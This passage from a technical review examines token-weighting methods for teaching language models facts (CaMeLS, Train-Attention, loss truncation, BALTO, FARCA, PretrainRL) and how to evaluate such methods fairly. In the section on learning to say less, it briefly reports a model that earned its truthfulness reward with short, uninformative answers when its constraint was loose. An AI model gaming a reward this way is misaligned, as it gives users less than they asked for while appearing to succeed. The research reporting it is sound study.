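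Hu and colleagues ran the inner loop on six documents in a row, so that the weighting model also learned to preserve facts from earlier documents. The outer loop keeps a copy of the question-answering model for each inner step, which takes a lot of memory, so they used DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, for both models. Once trained, the weighting model works without questions. It increased the time per document by about 1% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

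### What CaMeLS gained

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the documents | Documents in a stream | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingQA | news articles | 1,665 | 510 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,170 | 150 |
| ArchivalQA | *New York Times* paragraphs | 3,001 | 80 |

One CaMeLS weighting model was trained for each dataset and applied to models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families and to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the model used to learn the weights. CaMeLS did better than equal weights, salient spans and TF-IDF weights across the datasets. On StreamingQA, the relative gain in F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, was about 31% for GPT-2 XL and 19% for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. Salient spans and TF-IDF weights also helped the models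 learn from the documents, but less.

Most of the learned weights were either high or low, and proper nouns and numbers got high weights most often. To test whether part of speech alone was enough, Hu and colleagues gave every token either the average weight for its part of speech or the weight of a random token of the same kind. Both versions either did worse than equal weights or brought no significant gain. Rounding the learned weights to two values reduced the gain only slightly. The gain therefore depends much more on which names and numbers get a high weight than on the exact size of the weight.

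CaMeLS is the most direct support so far for the idea that noise drowns out facts, because the weights helped several models that weren't used to choose them. But Hu and colleagues did not measure the noise, and their results have another possible explanation. They trained every model to answer questions before training it on the documents. Ordinary training on articles can weaken that skill, so models trained that way may have learned facts that they could no longer give as answers.

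Hu and colleagues found evidence for this. With equal weights at the best learning rate, GPT-2 XL gradually got worse at answering the test questions as it trained on more articles, and it improved only after they trained it on questions again. CaMeLS still did better than this retrained model, so a loss of skill does not explain its whole advantage.

Every method caused forgetting, with performance on unrelated questions declining, but CaMeLS caused the smallest decline at the higher of two learning rates. A weighting model trained on one dataset also usually did better on another than the simpler methods did.

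CaMeLS improved answers much less than looking up the document did. Hu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 XL to answer ArchivalQA questions with a document in the prompt. With a random document, which forced the model to rely mostly on its parameters, F1 was 0.07. CaMeLS raised it to 0.12, while searching for the right document raised it to 0.68. Using both gave 0.71.

### Train-Attention

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024) use a similar pair of loops in *Train-Attention*. They define a token's importance as its expected usefulness for later tasks. For example, in "The president of the US is Biden", only the name is new to an outdated model. Their weighting model is a version of TinyLlama that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token, and they use it to train Llama-2-7B. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they reset the trained model to its starting parameters after every inner step.

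They also built a test, LAMA-CKL, that measures learning and forgetting separately. It contains 500 facts that the original models got wrong and 500 that they got right. The model trains on 500 Wikipedia passages that state the unknown facts, up to 30 times each, and then has to complete short sentences such as "Lochinvar is a". The table shows each method at its most successful point:

| Token weights | New facts learned | Passes through the text | Known facts retained |
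|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 11.5% | 16 | 81.7% |
| Rho-1 selection | 14.1% | 18 | 82.2% |
| Train-Attention | 42.9% | 4 | 89.8% |
| 1 on the answer, 0 elsewhere | 54.7% | 17 | 90.0% |

The comparison with Rho-1 is unfair to that method because Seo and colleagues used the starting model as the reference, without first training it on curated data. The excess loss is therefore zero for every token at the first step. Later it is highest for tokens whose loss has risen, or has fallen the least, and these may not be the ones worth learning.

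The last row gives the most direct evidence on the claim about equal weights. The researchers used hand-labelled data to mark the answer in each passage and removed everything else from the loss. The model read the same text in the same order but learned nearly five times as many facts and forgot fewer old ones. Zhang and Chen found a similar result in their artificial world, where the best design ended with higher accuracy in every run when it trained on answers alone.

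The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The marked tokens are exactly the answers to the test questions. Many questions concern occupations, employers or musical genres, where some answers are much more common than others. A model trained only on answers can learn which ones are common and guess better, even about people whose facts it has not learned. Testing it on people who do not appear in the passages would show how much of the gain comes from guessing. The result for equal weights is also surprisingly low for a model with 7 billion parameters trained many times on only 500 short passages. Seo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so equal weights might do better if all the parameters were trained.

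Their second test, TemporalWiki, uses successive versions of Wikipedia and separates facts that changed from facts that did not. With TinyLlama and one type of added parameters, the prediction error in the first test period was as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| Token weights | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 2.98 | 2.77 |
| Rho-1 selection | 2.95 | 2.72 |
| Train-Attention | 2.19 | 1.98 |

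Train-Attention improved both columns by 0.79, which suggests that the weights mostly helped the model with the form of the test, such as producing a short name after a subject and a relation. If they had mainly taught the model new facts, the score on changed facts should have improved more. Seo and colleagues noticed that the two scores tend to move together, which they attribute partly to the training text containing evidence for both kinds of fact. They designed LAMA-CKL to avoid this problem.

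Learning weights from questions requires documents paired with questions, about 21,000 pairs for StreamingQA and 4,166 for LAMA-CKL. Seo and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the questions where none exist. The choice of questions determines which words the weighting model learns to treat as important. A model trained only on questions about names and dates is not trained to raise the weight of "before", "never" or "botanist", even where the truth of a sentence depends on that word.

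## Removing or penalising false tokens

None of the weights described so far depends on whether a token is true. Suppose four in five web pages that state Marie Curie's year of birth give 1867 and the rest give 1868. As in the bridge example, a larger weight on both years leaves the ratio between them at four to one, and the model learns both the right year and the wrong one sooner.

Weights that favour badly predicted tokens do worse. Once the model has learned the usual year, "1868" has the higher loss. Let q be its probability for "1867", with the remainder on "1868". Under focal weights, treated as constants, the pushes on the score of "1867" cancel when

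0.8 × (1 − q)² = 0.2 × q²

This gives q = 2/3, so the model would output the wrong year a third of the time, although only a fifth of the pages contain it. TF-IDF can have a similar bias, because a mistaken name usually appears in fewer documents than the correct one.

Training does little on its own to filter out consistent falsehoods. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every error the generator could produce. When a single false rule produced the errors, the correct solution got 44% to 49%, falling below half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The model favoured the false rule in 72%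 of comparisons when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of comparisons when it supplied 80%.

Krestnikov also trained models on a mix of original Wikipedia paragraphs and copies that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. These experiments varied frequency, not token weights, but giving true and false names the same weight should not make models prefer the true ones either.

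*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a model pretrained on error-free text still produces false statements, so even a perfect filter would not prevent every error. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%.

### Loss as a sign of false training text

One way to look for false training text that takes little compute is to assume that it has a high loss. Kang and Hashimoto introduced loss truncation, which relies on this assumption, in 2020. The program keeps a running list of the losses on whole training examples and skips any example whose loss is above a cutoff, which can be set to exclude the highest fifth.

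Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the method by fine-tuning BART to summarise or simplify texts. They counted a date, number, proper noun or medical condition as an error if it did not appear in the source text. Many of the human-written summaries contain such errors. For example, some Cochrane summaries include a date, missing from the abstract, that shows how recent the evidence is.

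The table shows average losses after one pass through the data. The last two columns compare entities within summaries that contain at least one unsupported entity.

| Dataset | Text pairs | Loss on summaries with an unsupported entity | Loss on other summaries | Loss on unsupported entities | Loss on supported entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 4,459 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.59 | 0.33 |
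| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 1,697 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 2.07 | 0.44 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 23,590 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 3.39 | 0.30 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 311,971 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| XSum (BBC news) | 226,711 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

The loss on a whole summary barely separates the two groups, because most of its tokens are not entities and their losses hide the difference. The loss on entities alone separates them much better, except in XSum, where the unsupported entities were easier to predict. The whole-summary averages may exaggerate this contrast, possibly because they include the blank padding that fills short texts to a fixed length. For CNN/DailyMail, the averages fit the other figures only if entities make up less than half a percent of the tokens, which is implausible for news.

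Flores and Cohan therefore added up the losses on entity tokens only and skipped an example if this sum was above the cutoff. The method still drops or keeps whole examples, so it does not give each token its own weight. They also tried deleting every sentence with an unsupported entity from the training summaries, which requires no loss at all. The table gives the percentage of generated texts with at least one unsupported entity:

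| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Truncation by whole loss | Truncation by entity loss | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Entity loss halved the error rate on Cochrane and ASSET but did slightly worse than whole loss on the other three datasets. Flores and Cohan suggest those three are too noisy. Noise does not fully explain the pattern, since 68 of 100 Cochrane summaries contained an unsupported entity, compared with 74 for CNN/DailyMail. The ASSET comparison is also less direct because the two methods used different cutoffs.

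On Cochrane, the output's overlap with the reference summaries fell from 37.6 to 21.8 on a 100-point scale. The model may have left out more of the content, or it may have stopped imitating unsupported phrases about dates, though those phrases are probably too short to explain such a large drop.

An entity missing from the source may still be correct. One BBC summary attributed a flood to Storm Frank. The article did not mention the storm, so the name counts as unsupported even if it is correct.

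Giving individual tokens a weight of zero is feasible in pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used small classifiers to mark medical tokens and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while excluding those tokens from the loss. When they also hid the tokens from the model, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Dropping whole documents gave a factor of about 30. But while a classifier can recognise a medical term from the surrounding sentence, it would need information about the correct year of birth to recognise a wrong one.

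### Token-by-token credit in BALTO

Giving a false token a weight of zero stops the model from learning it but does not teach the model to avoid it. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to avoid false tokens. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each token has a credit, which works like a token weight but can be negative. GRPO, a common method, compares each answer's score with the average score of the answers to that question and gives every token in the answer the same credit.

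Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, object that this punishes mostly correct text. In answers to financial questions, only 2.8% of the tokens were hallucinated on average, but nearly 95% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination. Their method assigns credit in four steps:

1. A checking model extracts the factual claims from an answer and compares each one with the reference documents.
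2. In each unsupported claim, it marks the smallest wrong part, such as "11.4%" in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024".
3. A program matches the marked text to tokens and counts the wrong tokens (N⁻) and the tokens in supported claims (N⁺).
4. Each wrong token gets a credit of −1, each supported token gets N⁻ ÷ N⁺, and all other tokens get zero.

In an answer with 3 wrong and 60 supported tokens, each supported token gets a credit of 0.05, so the credits and penalties add up to zero. An answer without errors gets no credit, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts.

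The positive and negative credits balance, but their pushes on the scores generally do not, because a token's push is its credit times 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives that token. If the credits totalled 3 in each direction, and the model gave each wrong token a probability of 0.5 and each supported token 0.95, the downward pushes would total 1.5 and the upward ones 0.15. The model would then learn mainly which tokens to avoid.

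Li and Guo's team compared BALTO with other methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They counted an answer as faithful if the checker found no unsupported claim in it. They measured informativeness as the share of answers with at least as many claims as the original model's answer.

| Training | ConFiQA, faithful | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
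|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2% | 40.4% | reference | 34.6% | reference |
| whole answer, all or nothing | 92.8% | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| whole answer, share of correct claims | 94.5% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO, sign reversed for some claims | 94.8% | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 97.5% | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

Most of the improvement came simply from penalising unsupported claims. BALTO scored 3.0, 6.4 and 0.8 points higher on faithfulness than a method that rewarded the whole answer for its share of correct claims.

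Finer credit did not always help. FSPO scores the whole answer, then reverses the sign of the credit for claims that conflict with that score, such as a correct claim in a poor answer. On two of the three tests, it produced far less faithful answers than either whole-answer reward. When BALTO penalised whole claims instead of the wrong words, faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval fell to 82.4%. It fell to 78.2% without positive credit for supported tokens, and to 49.6% when each supported token received a fixed credit of 1.

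These tests measure agreement with a document rather than knowledge of the world. ConFiQA uses documents that contradict real facts, so a faithful answer can be false. The same checker supplied the training signal and graded faithfulness. The gain does not depend only on that checker, because a separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, rated answers from the share-of-claims reward above BALTO's in only 37% of comparisons on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, it rated the share-of-claims answers higher in 58% of comparisons on FinLLM-Eval.

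### Wrong labels and their cost

Human annotators reviewed the checker's work on 90 answers. It had found 92% of the unsupported claims, but 19% of the claims it flagged were supported. False alarms seem to do more harm than missed errors. When Li and Guo's team deliberately ignored 20% of the hallucinated tokens, faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they labelled 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, it fell to 76.5%. But the second change affects many more tokens. In an answer with 3 hallucinated and 60 supported tokens, it adds 12 false alarms, four times the number of real errors.

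Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to give unreliable verdicts less influence. Their program removes the sentence of evidence most similar to a claim and checks the claim again. If the verdict barely changes, it probably did not rest on the evidence, so it gets less weight. They trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and averaged its scores on four tests of factual accuracy:

| Training | Average score |
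|---|---|
| none | 17.9 |
| reward for correct final answers and format | 23.2 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |
| FARCA, credit spread over the sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA, all verdicts trusted equally | 24.4 |

Directing credit to the right tokens and discounting doubtful verdicts each accounted for about one point. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, the score rose only from 1.3 to 3.6 out of 100.

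Producing the labels is practical in fine-tuning. In BALTO, computing the reward took about a third of the training time, and locating the exact words added only about 1%. Labelling is harder in pretraining, which covers far more text and usually has no reference documents. A model uses roughly a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it. A checker as large as the model being trained would therefore add at least a third to the computation needed for pretraining, before it searched for any evidence.

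### Learning to say less

A model can avoid false statements by making fewer statements. BALTO's informativeness score of 57.9% on FinLLM-Eval means 42% of the answers contained fewer claims than before. Some of the missing claims were presumably false, so the score overstates the loss of useful content. For Qwen3-4B, the product of faithfulness and informativeness fell from 57.1% before training to 37.3% afterwards.

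In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) examined this effect with a much simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise, and the resulting credit applies equally to every token. This reward reduced the proportion of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a reward for the share of correct claims reduced it to 40.6%. In BALTO's experiments, the share-of-claims reward did better than the all-or-nothing one, so the best whole-answer reward probably depends on the task and the checker.

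After training, the average biography contained 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the model answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had learned to withhold doubtful claims but had gained almost no knowledge. Chen and colleagues also limited how far the model could move from its original behaviour. When this limit was too loose, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers.

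Penalties can also bring out what a model has already learned. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that a few hundred wrong answers improved accuracy in a restricted domain more than thousands of correct ones. The wrong answers contained little of the information needed to answer correctly, so the model must already have learned much of it but assigned too much probability to plausible alternatives.

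BALTO and FARCA show that credit for individual tokens can work better than credit for a whole answer or sentence, but this is weak evidence that equal weights in pretraining caused the errors. The compared models all started from the same pretraining, and the checker gave them information about truth that the pretraining loss does not contain, which could help a model pretrained under any weights. Chen and colleagues also removed many false statements while giving every token in an answer the same credit.

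### Frequent facts that crowd out rare ones

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, blame the uneven frequency of facts rather than the token weights. If "brand A's shoes are red" appears in a corpus a thousand times as often as "brand B's shoes are blue", the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. They lower the probability of the frequent wrong answer while teaching the model the rare correct one.

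They first have the model generate its most probable answers to many questions of one type, such as questions about capitals. The 20 most common answers form a pool, from which they draw five wrong answers per question. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares a correct answer with a wrong one. Let r be the change in the log probability of the correct answer since training began, minus the change for the wrong answer. The loss is

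−ln [1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βr))]

where β is a constant, here 0.1. Unlike a token weight, this loss uses wrong answers that need not appear in the training text, and it compares whole answers. Every token in the correct answer has the same positive credit, and every token in the wrong answer has the matching negative credit.

The loss can also fall while the correct answer becomes less likely. If its probability halves and that of the wrong answer drops to a tenth, r is ln 5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary next-token loss. Accuracy on PopQA was:

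| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| next-token loss alone | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| both | 37.7% | 48.6% |

DPO alone made the models less accurate on PopQA, though it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a second set of questions from 20.7% to 33.8%. Despite its name, PretrainRL continues the training of finished base models. Liu and colleagues do not describe any separate test questions, so the scores probably measure how well the models memorised the facts they trained on. Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a test of reasoning, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

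About two thirds of the gain on PopQA came from ordinary, equally weighted next-token training on the same facts. The rest may not come entirely from suppressing wrong answers, because DPO also gives extra reward to the correct answer's tokens, much as a larger token weight would. Training with a larger weight on the answers and no wrong examples would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues did not include that comparison.

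## Judging whether new weights made a model more truthful

Suppose a model trained with extra weight on names, dates and numbers answers more questions correctly than one trained with equal weights. The extra weight may have taught it more facts, but it may also have been trained with a better learning rate, or it may guess names more often and sometimes be right. Ruling out the last two explanations takes several comparison models and more than one measure.

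### The comparison models

All the models should start from the same parameters and train on the same text in the same order, for the same number of steps. Suppose the marking procedure labels 6% of the tokens as answers. A basic test then has four models:

| Model | Tokens with four times the weight of the rest |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | none |
| Facts | the 6% marked as answers |
| Random | a random 6% |
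| Function words | function words that make up 6% of all tokens |

In every model the weights should average 1.

The random model is the shuffled control described earlier. *GAW-PO* lowers the weight of some tokens in answers that a model should learn to avoid. Its chosen weights led to scores 2.09 points higher than a uniform weight with the same average, and 3.36 points higher than random weights. A comparison with random weights alone would have overstated the method's benefit, because random weights did worse than the uniform weight. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, the choice of tokens made a larger difference. Dropping a chosen 10% of tokens from the ordinary loss led to 45.7% accuracy on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 35.0% for a random 10%.

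Random tokens should also cluster the way names do. A name often covers several tokens in a row, so scattered single tokens are a poor match. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* includes a control that selects random unbroken stretches of text. For a test of facts, a program could move the marking of each stretch to a random place in the same document. It should do this once, before training, because drawing new places on every pass through the data would even out the tokens' average weights over many passes.

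The function-word model puts the extra weight on function words instead of facts. If equal weights give facts too little influence on training, this model should recall even fewer facts than the equal-weights model. But function words have a low loss, so a weight of 4 on them changes training less than the same weight on names. A fifth model could put the weight on verbs and adjectives that are as hard to predict as the names. If it recalled as many facts as the facts model, the benefit would come from emphasising hard words in general.

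The table shows how to read the main outcomes, with each model's recall compared with that of the equal-weights model:

| Facts | Random | Function words | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | same | same or worse | Extra weight on facts helps the model to learn them |
| better | better | better | The equal-weights model had a badly tuned learning rate |
| better | worse | worse | Extra weight on facts helps by more than unequal weights cost |
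| same | same | same | Equal weights did not hold these facts back, or a weight of 4 was too small to matter |
| worse | worse | worse | Unequal weights made training noisier without helping the facts |

If all the models do equally well, the loss on the marked tokens can help tell the two explanations apart. If the facts model did not lower even that loss, the weight was probably too small.

### A separate learning rate for each model

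Lee, Ko and colleagues (*Learning Rate Matters*, 2026) examined 64 papers on variants of LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. In 46 of them, the results came from a single fixed learning rate. The researchers then tuned the original method and nine proposed improvements separately. Two of the methods needed learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, but at their best settings all ten methods performed within 1% to 2% of one another.

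Comparisons of pretraining methods have the same problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten optimisers, including several reported to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. With careful tuning, the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also flip late in training as the learning rate fell, so a lead halfway through a run is weak evidence that a method will finish ahead.

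Designs that give most tokens a weight of zero need particular care. In one of its controls, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trains on a random 20% of the tokens. Dividing the summed loss by the number of all tokens would make the gradient about five times smaller than dividing by the number of selected ones. Even with the smaller divisor, the gradient is noisier. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule for batches with varying numbers of counted tokens, which multiplies the learning rate by

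√(counted tokens ÷ usual number of tokens)

If only 6% of the tokens count, the rule gives about a quarter of the usual rate. That is a sensible starting point, but a search is still needed.

Each model should get the same number of trial runs, and its learning rate should be the one that gives the highest recall on a separate set of questions. Choosing the rate by average loss would favour the equal-weights model, because it is trained to minimise that loss.

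### Choosing the facts

A small model cannot learn most of the facts in a general quiz. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses 7,731 facts, each linking two things, such as Warsaw and Poland. Only 601 of these pairs occurred together more than ten times in a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, so the study tests only facts with at least ten joint occurrences. Without such a limit, thousands of unlearnable facts could hide a real effect of the weights. But extra weight should help rare facts most, so results should be broken down by frequency instead of reported as a single average.

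Using invented facts makes it possible to count exactly how often a model has seen each one. With real facts, counting the texts that mention both Warsaw and Poland gives too high a number, because some of those texts don't state how the two are related. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. A test of new weights could use facts that appear 10, 30, 100 and 300 times. At 1,000 appearances, every model might be so close to its maximum accuracy that the test couldn't show a difference between them.

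The uncertainty in the measured gain also depends on the number of questions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the facts model correctly answers 80 that the equal-weights model missed but misses 50 that the equal-weights model got right. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(80 + 50) ÷ 1,000, or 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 5 points. This interval accounts only for the choice of questions. Results also vary between training runs, and measuring that variation requires repeating each run with different random seeds.

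### Average loss mixes confidence with accuracy

Average loss on held-out text can be worse for the model that answers more questions correctly. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse the simple case of questions with two possible answers. If a model is right a fraction a of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability c, its average loss is

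−a ln c − (1 − a) ln (1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93 nats, while one that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.67. Choosing by loss would select the second model, even though it is less accurate. Its lower loss does reflect something useful, since its confidence matches its accuracy.

Average loss can also be close to zero on a text the model gets wrong, because one wrong token adds little to an average over thousands. Veličković and colleagues prove, for a broad class of transformers, that a model that copies one long string of bits correctly and with near certainty must miscopy some other string on which its average loss is close to zero. A biography with one wrong date is a less extreme example.

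Some token weights raise a model's confidence by themselves. According to *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026), DFT makes predictions sharper as training goes on. A model trained this way could have a high loss on rare continuations even if its preferred answers were correct.

### When a few hard tokens dominate the mean

In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) found a problem with average loss that is the opposite of the usual complaint that easy tokens outweigh the important ones. They wrote 120 facts about fictional things and phrased each as 30 questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 20 of the phrasings and tested it on the other 10, or 1,200 questions in total. After each of 12 passes (epochs) through the data, they measured the loss on the correct answers and the share of questions the model got wrong.

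Between epochs 5 and 12, the mean loss rose by 60%, to 0.346 nats. Failures rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 12.4% to 15.2%. By then the median loss was about 0.0001 nats, so the model was almost certain of at least half of what it had to predict. The increase in the mean came from the hardest cases. The table shows how closely several summaries of the loss followed the failure rate over the 12 epochs, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

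| Summary of the loss | Correlation with failures, most likely answer | Correlation with failures, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| median | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 95th percentile | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 99th percentile | −0.09 | −0.25 |

At epoch 12, the 20 test questions with the highest loss were mostly fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about the capital of the fictional Zephyria. The model tended to write a question mark in the blank, but it answered correctly when the question had another form. These losses were therefore due to the question format rather than a missing fact.

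The median is not a safe replacement, however. Its high correlation comes largely from the first few epochs, when the loss and the failures fell together. Afterwards the median kept falling while failures rose slightly. The median was lowest at epoch 12, where accuracy was 84.8%. The mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest at epoch 4, which had the highest accuracy, 87.7%. The mean was therefore useful for deciding when to stop training, even though it was a poor measure of how much worse the model had become.

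A second experiment is closer to a comparison of token weights. Guo and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories, some in the ordinary way and others to imitate another model's most probable next tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the stories the models wrote. Among the ordinary models, which differed in size, learning rate and length of training, lower mean loss went almost perfectly with higher ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.98. Among a group of 15 model versions that were mostly imitators, the correlation was only −0.19 for mean loss but −0.91 for median loss.

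Imitating only the likeliest tokens made typical tokens easier to predict and rare ones harder. Token weights also improve some predictions at the expense of others, so average loss may be least reliable for comparing models trained with different weights. The model rated best for story quality was the worst at predicting improbable tokens, which in ordinary text include many rare facts, and the ratings did not measure whether the stories were true. A test of factual recall is most useful if it reports the mean, median and 95th percentile of the loss separately for each kind of token.

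### Averaging over the tokens that matter

Another remedy is to leave most tokens out of the average. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, did this to measure how well models use long documents. Their measure, LongPPL, works as follows:

1. A separate, capable model predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding document and once with only the last 4,096 tokens.
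2. A program keeps a token if the full document raises its log probability by more than 2 nats, which means that the token becomes at least 7.4 times as likely.
3. It also requires a probability above 13.5% with the full document, to exclude tokens that remain hard to predict.
4. The model under test gets a perplexity over the remaining tokens only.

Fewer than 10% of the tokens in a collection of government reports depended strongly on distant text. Across a range of models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, compared with −0.11 for ordinary perplexity. On two other tests, the correlations for LongPPL were −0.86 and −0.84, while those for ordinary perplexity were about 0.3, so models with lower perplexity tended to do slightly worse.

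This is good evidence that equal averaging can hide an ability that depends on few tokens. But LongPPL measures how well a model uses a document, not facts stored in the parameters, and its advantage over ordinary perplexity depends on the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out the reasoning in training examples. In that paper, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

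Two findings about LongPPL also apply to facts. LongPPL could not distinguish good models from bad ones when the model under test selected the tokens, so the tokens should be chosen using labels or another model. Graded weights also worked much less well than keeping or dropping each token, and their correlation on LongBench was −0.43.

Fang and colleagues also trained models using this idea, giving up to five times the weight to tokens that became more likely given the full document. On one set of books, Llama-2-7B's accuracy at retrieving a line from a long text was 46%, compared with 24% under equal weights. The broader LongBench score rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. The extra predictions increased training compute by about 80%, so comparing models at the same number of steps does not compare them at equal compute. The weighted models still did better for most of the training when the researchers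 compared them by elapsed time.

### Whether the fact explains the difference in loss

A model can assign a higher probability to a true sentence than to a false one for reasons unrelated to the fact. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested for this with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few pivotal tokens, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They compared perplexity token by token and calculated how much of the difference fell on the pivotal tokens.

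In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the pivotal tokens contributed more than other tokens but did not always account for the whole difference. They accounted for at most about half of it in two tests of grammar, and sometimes all of it in a test of ambiguous sentences. In some tests, part of the difference fell on the full stop, perhaps because the models assigned a high probability to the sentence continuing. High accuracy was not associated with a high share of the difference on the pivotal tokens.

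The tests covered grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes, but the method could also be useful for facts. One could compare "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." and the same sentence with Kraków in place of Warsaw. If a weighted model's preference for the true sentence grew mainly because of the city name, the model probably learned something about her birthplace, but if it grew because of the full stop, the model probably did not. Some of the growth can come from other words without being a problem, because a false city can also make the correct year harder to predict.

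### Recall, false claims and refusals

A model that recalls more facts can also make more false claims. The table shows invented results for 1,000 questions. Recall is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Recall | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 400 | 300 | 300 | 40% | 43% |
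| weighted model that knows more | 450 | 250 | 300 | 45% | 36% |
| weighted model that guesses more | 450 | 400 | 150 | 45% | 47% |
| weighted model that says less | 350 | 150 | 500 | 35% | 30% |

Recall alone would not distinguish the second row from the third. The last model would look best if we compared only error rates, though it may know no more than the first. Making every model answer every question, as Chen and colleagues did with PopQA, separates what a model knows from how willing it is to answer.

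Researchers should test the model on longer texts, such as biographies, as well as quizzes, because extra weight on names changes how often a model includes names without being asked for them. In the longer texts, they should count true and false claims separately. If both rise by half, the share of false claims stays the same, but readers see more of them.

The test also needs a reliable way to score answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared automatic scoring with the verdicts of a human annotator. Exact matching against the reference answer agreed with the annotator on 63% of answers to general questions and 71% of answers to medical ones. Scoring by another language model agreed on more than 93% of both. If weighting makes answers shorter or more like dictionary entries, exact-match scores could rise because of the change in style rather than a gain in knowledge.

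In the same study, models are trained to add an "I don't know" marker after doubtful answers. One useful measure is then the needless refusal rate, the share of correct answers that have the marker.

Finally, the test should include questions that the starting model could already answer and whose answers do not appear in the new training text, because a loss of old facts can cancel out a gain in new ones. It should also include unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and ordinary writing.

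### Whether extra weight on unknown facts can backfire

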